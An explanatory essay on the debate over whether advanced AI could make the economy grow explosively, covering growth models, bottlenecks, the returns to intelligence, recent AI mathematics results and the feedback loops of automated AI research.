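# Could advanced AI make the economy grow explosively? The dispute over intelligence, coordination and physical limits

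## The two positions and the growth terms they use

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast the economy could grow once machines can do most of the work that people do now. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the 1870s, and many economists expect roughly the same for the rest of this century. Some AI researchers and a few economists think advanced AI could push growth to 30% a year or more. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary from AI Frontiers, compares published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points.

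The dispute concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do most or all of the work people now do, with effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Some writers include a growth rate in the definition. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) quotes his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used the term for AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year. A definition based on what the AI can do is more useful because it leaves the effect on growth as an open question.

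### What each side expects

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known statements of the optimistic position in a long 2024 essay. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces the essay's central prediction that, with AI, biology and medicine could make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He later repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the AI he has in mind is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields".

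Cotra goes much further. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things radically faster than people could, and within a year or two to reach "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes her and splits the argument into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all of AI research. The second is that enough of these very capable AIs could then build almost anything in a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible but thinks hardly anyone has examined the second. That claim depends on how hard each technology is to make, since a nuclear weapon, for example, is harder to develop than an axe no matter who develops it.

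Many growth economists take the other side, though few of them think AI is unimportant. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but he doubts the change will be fast. A desktop computer today holds 100 million times more transistors than people in the 1970s could use, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which one. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones expected AI to change the world much more than the internet did, and warned that this may take 30 years instead of 5.

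Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, concedes even more on the technical side. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, he said he would adopt the most common answer among researchers at the AI laboratories as his own technical forecast for 2030. He disagrees with some of them about what happens next, when firms, regulators and suppliers have to change what they do. He also warned against treating the loudest voices as typical. In the forecasting surveys he has worked on, the economist Daron Acemoglu is at about the 1st percentile and Amodei at about the 99th, and neither is representative of his profession.

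### The strong view and two weaker ones

"Mathematical essentialism" is a label, though not an established one, for the strongest form of the optimistic position. It holds that physical and biological problems are fundamentally mathematical, so enough computation and reasoning would solve them quickly. If this view is right, a sufficiently capable machine could work out a cure for a disease or a design for a fusion reactor mostly by reasoning, and laboratory experiments would be needed mainly to confirm the answer.

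People who expect great things from AI often hold a weaker position. Amodei, for example, believes roughly that AI will greatly speed up research but that cells will take as long to grow as they ever did. He rejects both the idea that data and social factors will leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add and the opposite extreme. He expects "some messy admixture" of the two that varies by task and field. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much an extra unit of intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. In a footnote quoted by a commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than one might imagine, because those returns diminish. His forecast for biology amounts to an enormous, tenfold speed-up, but it covers only one field and doesn't assume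 that biology can advance by reasoning alone, as mathematics can.

The economic case for very fast growth depends mostly on a separate claim, that AI will replace most labour. This claim does not require machines to be cleverer than people. An economy cannot now manufacture more workers at will, but it could if AI systems could do the work. Davidson describes the loop that would follow: more ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. Evidence that drug discovery will always need slow experiments would badly weaken mathematical essentialism, but would weaken the argument for this loop less. AI could also transform research while nurses and electricians carry on much as before.

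### Three kinds of bottleneck

Sceptics reply to all of these claims by pointing to bottlenecks, a word that covers obstacles with different causes and different remedies.

Sometimes the obstacle is a task that AI cannot do. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 published debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line with some very fast workers and some slow ones, which moves at the pace of the slowest. Economists call a task a *weak link* if the final product needs it and it improves so slowly that it holds back the whole. Better AI or better robots can remove this kind of obstacle.

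A *coordination bottleneck* is a delay that arises when every task can be done but several parties, such as firms, regulators, neighbours and suppliers, must agree or change together. The economist Luis Garicano gives an example from medicine in Epoch AI's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*. Researchers can generate as many ideas for new proteins as they like, but they have no medicine until the US drug regulator approves it, and doctors then still have to use it. A more intelligent AI would not automatically have the authority to approve a drug, but it might shorten the wait. The optimistic argument in AI Frontiers is that AI, unlike steam or electricity, could speed up its own adoption by doing the compliance work and streamlining approvals.

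The remaining obstacle is physical. Land, energy, metals and specialised equipment can run short regardless of what people agree to do. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider economies whose growth accelerates until it meets such a limit, possibly one that has not mattered for generations. With ingenuity, people can make a scarce material go further or find a substitute, but these solutions still require mining, construction and transport.

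Projects tend to run into several of these problems at once. A new data centre needs electricity, a permit for the power line and electricians to connect it, and getting one of these does little good without the other two.

### Growth arithmetic

*Real GDP* is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, corrected for price changes. If a country makes the same goods as last year but charges 5% more for them, its real GDP does not change. *Gross world product* is the same measure for the whole world. It has recently grown about 3% a year. This is somewhat faster than the 2% growth in income per person in the richest countries, because it also includes population growth and the faster growth of poorer countries that are catching up.

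Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the size of an economy over time. The *doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. For an annual rate g, written as a decimal, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, this is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

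| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.003 |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.03 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

*Explosive growth* usually means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, the threshold Davidson uses and roughly ten times the recent rate. Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the 2023 debate, requires growth of at least ten times the past century's average annual rate, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy takes that to mean 20% a year for income per person. He calculates that income would then multiply about sixfold in ten years, a gain that takes about 90 years at 2% a year. He points out that 90 years was once enough time to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

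A *level effect* permanently raises an economy's output but raises its growth rate only temporarily. For example, if a technology raises output by 10% in total and takes ten years to spread, growth is about one percentage point higher during those years and then returns to its earlier rate. A *growth effect* raises the growth rate permanently, so the gain keeps compounding. The two are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers compares Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% productivity gain with a scenario of 18% annual growth from the economist Anton Korinek and calls the difference 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, so the annual rates differ by a factor of more than 200.

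The last pair of terms describes how inputs combine. Butter and margarine are *substitutes* because a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Flour and an oven are *complements* because more flour doesn't help a baker whose only oven is full. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If one input's price halves relative to the other's, an elasticity of 2 means buyers use four times as much of it relative to the other input, and relative spending on it doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by almost a third. When the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap shrinks as a share of total cost, and the input that is still scarce limits output.

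Much of the dispute depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between the economy's tasks is above or below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put it well below 1, which means that even an unlimited supply of some tasks leaves total output finite. They still expect automation to speed up growth, but very gradually.

### Two readings of the growth record

The case for expecting growth to continue at its past rate begins with Jones's chart of American income per person over 150 years. Apart from the Depression and the recovery around the Second World War, income stays close to a line rising 2% a year. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period. None of them seems to have changed the long-run rate, Jones says in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest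 for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Perhaps the economy needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2%, in which case AI could be the next invention that sustains that rate.

Clancy explains how constant automation can produce constant growth, using a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this version, invention requires many tasks, all of them necessary, and machines take over 1% of them each year. The people who used to do those tasks retrain, so each remaining task gets about 1% more workers. But new ideas also become harder to find, so each task needs about 1% more hours every year. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2% even as machines do a growing share of the work.

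Davidson accepts the 150 years of steady growth but points out that the growth rate of world output has risen over the past 10,000 years. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern would give growth of 30% a year within decades. One curve fitted to the data reaches infinite output by 2047, which is physically impossible but shows how sharply growth has accelerated.

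Some growth theorists explain the bend with a feedback loop. Many people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, which has more ideas, makes everyone more productive. For most of history the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas in turn. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries, because families there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. On this account, growth is steady at 2% because extra output no longer leads to more people, and AI that can stand in for human researchers would restore the loop.

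The long series is less reliable than the short one because figures for the ancient world are partly guesswork. Davidson relies on the recent record for near-term forecasts and gives the longer one more weight for forecasts further ahead. Besiroglu adds that China, South Korea and others have achieved double-digit growth in living memory. That shows how quickly a country can build, but those countries were largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Clancy grants that growth has accelerated before, but he doubts the comparison because, in economists' usual explanations, none of those accelerations came from a sudden influx of intelligence.

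Besiroglu and Clancy also disagree about why a century of automation did not change the growth rate. Besiroglu argues that each machine took over a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around it. In his view, AI that could do anything a person can do would take over many parts at once, and the number of chips grows as fast as investors pay for them. Clancy replies that books and calculators were already taking over mental work and rising wages gave firms ever more reason to automate, yet the growth rate did not change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues on the optimists' side that a model fitted to the past 40 years assumes research will keep working as it did then, which AI may be changing. Clancy and Besiroglu come close to agreeing that explosive growth most likely requires machines to take over human tasks much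 faster than they did in the last century, or to take over all of them.

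## The argument that enough intelligence solves physical and biological problems

The argument for mathematical essentialism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and AI then improves very fast.
2. Problems in physics, biology and engineering have solutions that a good enough reasoner can find from data that people already have or could easily get.
3. Finding a solution takes most of the time, while building and testing it take little.
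4. Technologies that would otherwise have taken decades therefore arrive within years.

A person can accept some of these premises and reject others. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could carry one into space. Epoch AI cites this as evidence that people can work out on paper what a future technology will need. But building and testing took decades, and the first rocket did not reach space until 1944.

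### Who holds which premise

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory DeepMind, once described its mission in two steps, "Solve Intelligence" and "Use it to solve everything else". The Gradient quotes him in a sceptical 2023 essay, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. The slogan implies that reasoning can solve almost any problem. But it gives no dates and does not specify how many experiments the second step would involve, so it is weak evidence that Hassabis expects technology to advance by reasoning alone.

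Ajeya Cotra's prediction of near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two depends on all three premises, because it leaves very little time to build and test such a craft. As Epoch AI reconstructs her reasoning, technology advances slowly mainly because the world has too few very able workers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra complained that the idea of human-level AI has been watered down as it has become mainstream, so some people who disagree with her may have a weaker AI in mind.

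In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. But he rejects the idea that they would transform the world within seconds or days. He thinks shortages of other things can limit the value of extra intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do.

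The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware and conversations with people also take time. Many experiments also have to happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes three months, it will last two and a half years even if the thinking in between takes no time. Amodei accepts that a project as large as a cure for cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

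Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei thinks a superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The essentialist's second premise fails in a field like this because the data that would settle the question don't exist and are expensive to get.

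Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows roughly exponentially, and better reasoning can't supply the missing precision. If the error doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a reliable forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

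Human constraints include laws, clinical trial rules, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that work but have had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. The last constraint is the laws of physics, under which nothing travels faster than light and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

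Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, and he treats only the laws of physics as absolute. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then increasingly able to get around these limits. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

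For biology his answer is a tenfold speed-up, and his reasoning is the most detailed defence of the premise that finding solutions takes most of the time. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long series of experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system that CRISPR uses, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Because many such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

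The CRISPR example is persuasive but benefits from hindsight. In the 1980s nobody knew which of the many odd features of bacteria would prove useful, and checking them all would have taken laboratory work. Success also brings scientists better laboratories and more money, which could also explain why the same people keep making discoveries. Amodei calls his forecasts guesses and says they could easily be wrong.

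The essay in The Gradient makes a different objection to the premise about data, arguing that much of what people know has never been written down. A beginner with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe probably won't cook a great meal, because the beginner lacks practical knowledge that an experienced cook has. Experienced engineers and doctors have the same kind of knowledge, and an AI that had read everything would still lack it. The essay accepts that AI could learn by working in the real world, but it would then learn only as fast as that work happens.

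### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics should be the easiest case for those who argue that enough intelligence brings rapid progress. Mathematicians need no laboratory, permit or supplier, and they have nothing left to build once a proof is correct. If greater intelligence doesn't bring rapid progress in mathematics, it is unlikely to do so in biology.

AI has improved rapidly at mathematics. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematical problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections probably explain only a small part of the rise.

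That autumn, AI systems began to solve famous open research problems, which, unlike test problems, have no known answers. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

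On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can stop being smooth, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. The group that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. Staff told some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't, and later passed useful findings between groups. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

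The agents built on the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to make a fluid's speed blow up by combining an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. The outside force in their construction could become irregular, and the remaining step was to keep it smooth. OpenAI's system completed that step in days, at a computing cost that one of the company's researchers put at several million dollars. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up research once people have found an approach, but weaker evidence about whether AI would have found the approach itself.

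The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would not rush its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed the harder result, a blowup with no outside force, but nobody else can fully check it until they release a file of numerical data.

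OpenAI's next release was much larger and less reliable. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by the company's commercial ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that the company revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers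 on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how many problems the model has solved.

The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the number of primes can deviate from its average pattern. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a much weaker result about the same question. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read.

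Volunteers checked the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. A computer can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people must first check that the statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Experts had already vetted a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself. The two communities have "full confidence" in it, even though Alpöge does not yet fully understand the parts that Claude supplied.

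These results quickly overtook expert expectations. Klowden and Tao wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (March 2026) that a completely autonomous AI still could not resolve deep mathematical conjectures. Neither famous proof strictly contradicts them, because both had some human direction, though the human share of the work has become small. OpenAI's staff guided its agents, and Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me".

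A further case suggests that a shortage of talent had been holding mathematics back. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists chosen by the company accepted the proof in November. It builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. An economy that can run thousands of copies of an AI mathematician no longer has to wait for such people. Witten doubts that the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, will be solved soon, because the AI would have no comparable earlier work to build on.

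### Problems whose answers need checking against the world

The results in mathematics strongly support one part of the essentialist argument, that more machine reasoning can turn decades of waiting into days of work. How much of this carries over to physics and biology depends first on how easily an answer can be checked. AI systems produce many wrong proofs, but rejecting them with Lean takes little effort. TechSpot explains that these automatic checks also help train the models, since a system can try a problem, have its answer checked and try again if it failed. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

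Suppose an AI proposes a thousand candidate solutions and only the last one works. If a computer can check each candidate in one second, the search takes about 17 minutes. If each check takes a week in a laboratory that can test only one candidate at a time, the search takes about 19 years. More laboratories would help, and so would an AI that made better proposals. If the right answer were among the first ten candidates, the laboratory would need at most ten weeks. The essentialist therefore has to claim that intelligence improves guesses enough to make slow checks unimportant. Success in mathematics doesn't test this claim, because checks there are quick and an AI can succeed even if most of its guesses are bad.

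Mathematics also differs from the sciences in that a proof can be correct even if its equations don't describe the physical world exactly. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, whereas real water consists of molecules and never moves infinitely fast. The proof is about the equations, so it has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine points out. Witten likewise expects the Yang–Mills proof to have little effect on how physicists work, because the theory already made extremely accurate predictions. Engineers and doctors need to know whether the equations describe a real object, and only measurements can establish that.

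Physicists have good equations for fluids and particles, but nobody has equations of similar accuracy for a living cell or a human body. An AI would first have to find such equations or work out how to do without them.

### Can mathematics describe living systems well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that such equations will never exist. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) uses this claim to argue that machines will never match human intelligence. They say the only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They believe no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain.

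The argument depends on its definition of a complex system. Predictive models rely on regular behaviour, and complex systems are irregular in at least two ways. Averages over time or over many cases lose essential information, and the system's next step depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. For example, the average reaction of a thousand patients to a drug might describe none of them well, and a patient's reaction might depend on a childhood infection.

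Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that any new mathematics that made it possible would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that such an advance will never come. In a later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they apply the argument to nature in general. They say mathematics will only ever yield predictive models of small portions of reality, and they dismiss the hope that engineers will soon program cells as they program computers. If they are right, the essentialist's premise that reasoning can find the solutions is false for most of biology.

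William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only a practical impossibility. He points out that their argument covers the known types of mathematical model. To show that the task is logically impossible, they would have to prove that no other type could exist, and they offer no such proof. He also objects that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can predict, which assumes much of what they want to show. The complex-systems specialists they cite disagree and call these systems algorithmic.

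Rapaport also denies that AI has to emulate the brain. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means following the same procedure in detail, from simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. Most AI researchers need only simulation. The results don't have to be perfect either. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if it causes some that a human would have avoided.

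The evidence since then on machine intelligence favours Rapaport. Klowden and Tao note that AI systems prove theorems without directly reproducing how human mathematicians solve problems. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that proving theorems is a narrow skill, and they have always accepted that AI can excel at narrow skills. But their claim that only a copy of the brain could match human intelligence looks much weaker now that programs that don't copy the brain have solved problems the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

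Rapaport's reply helps the essentialist less on the question of modelling nature. A forecast about the next ten years fails if scientists can't model cells well enough in that time, even if such models are logically possible. AI might invent the missing mathematics, and the events of 2026 make this more plausible than it was when Landgrebe and Smith wrote their book. But the famous proofs of that autumn answer old questions about existing equations and do not provide a new way to predict living systems.

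The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Rapaport thinks imperfect models are often good enough to act on, and Landgrebe and Smith believe progress comes from flexible rules of thumb, which let people intervene in a system without describing it fully. A doctor, for example, can use an effective drug without a complete model of the body. But finding out where an imperfect model is wrong takes experiments on real cells, animals and patients. The essentialist's timetable depends on how many of these experiments a very intelligent researcher could skip.

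## How experiments and trials limit faster research

Growth economists treat research as a kind of production, in which researchers use existing knowledge to produce new ideas. Their standard equation gives the conditions under which growth would accelerate, and it helps estimate how much slow experiments hold back research.

### The idea production function

The *idea production function* relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries:

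new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Q is the stock of existing ideas, which economists usually measure by its effects, such as how much the same workers and machines can produce. The constant q sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much researchers lose by working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, because some duplicate each other's work. Economists call this loss the stepping-on-toes effect, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

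The exponent φ (phi) measures whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. A new microscope makes later discoveries easier, which raises φ. But people can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones first, which lowers φ.

Growth depends on new ideas as a share of the existing stock, which is q × R^λ × Q^(φ − 1). If research effort (R) is constant, this share rises as the stock (Q) grows when φ is greater than 1, stays the same when φ is 1, and falls when φ is less than 1. When φ is less than 1, ideas can grow steadily only if research effort keeps increasing. If effort grows at a rate n, ideas eventually grow at a rate of λn / (1 − φ). For example, with λ at 0.75 and φ at −0.5, research effort has to grow 4% a year to produce 2% annual growth in ideas.

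### Research productivity has been falling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It finds that the number of researchers has risen a lot while their productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain that pace as they had in the early 1970s. The paper finds the same pattern in the other industries, products and firms it examines.

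Research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, according to a passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. Research effort therefore has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register reported in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

This puts φ far below 1 and gives a rough idea of what explosive growth would take. If the pattern held, making ideas grow ten times as fast would require research effort to grow ten times as fast too, doubling every 16 months. No country can train scientists at that rate. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Falling research productivity would therefore not rule out explosive growth if AI running on chips could do everything a researcher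 does.

### When AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems can do AI research as well as people can, and let Q stand for the efficiency of their software. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to Q. The two exponents then add, so progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. This condition is easier to meet than φ greater than 1.

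For example, with λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, the sum is 1.25 and each doubling of Q takes about 16% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a little over six years. With φ at −0.5, the sum is 0.25. Each doubling then takes 68% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

A quantity that reaches infinity in a finite time has what mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Proponents believe the equation could describe reality well for a while, until growth reaches some limit.

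The research group Forethought thinks the sum could well exceed 1. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Another Forethought paper, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain the acceleration. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, though both involve factories and would take longer.

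*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such loops strengthen each other. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.5%, and that 1% better chips speed up each kind of research by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement in either speeds up its own research by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, software research speeds up by 1.2% and chip research by 1%, and together they can keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a simpler condition, that each dollar spent on running AI has to return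 more than a dollar of output.

In their simulation, which they call simple and calibrate to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation advances fast enough. A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still doubt that anyone could automate laboratory work and clinical trials at that speed.

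### Are the loops already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop within AI research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even without further growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1.

1. The return to research shows how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
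2. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. At this value, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
3. The effect of capability on research effort shows how much one extra point helps researchers. Nobody has measured it well.

The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

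To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points. At the threshold of 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be further from the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

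This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year. If algorithms improved tenfold each year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Research effort may be growing faster than it used to, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

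Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that the answer depends mostly on this number. In that model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks and to do each one with less computing. If AI needed less computing but still couldn't do some essential task, the people doing that task would slow the rest of the research. If it learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power would have to be divided among more tasks. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. AI progress sustains itself in 49% of simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress.

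These estimates all concern AI research, which could speed up without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. A company can quickly test whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise improving algorithms over and over. It may learn much less about how to run a factory or treat a patient.

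### Thinking faster does not shorten every step

Ord adds that a singularity would also need the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. An AI has to design its successor, which then has to be trained and tested before it can design the next one. If each round takes at least a month, the improvements may get larger every month, but they can't become infinite in a finite time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related limit, which is that extra AI researchers help less when they can't divide the work among themselves.

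Even AI research depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. More AI researchers would have more ideas to test, but they would have to share the same computers. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it may overestimate how quickly AI research could accelerate.

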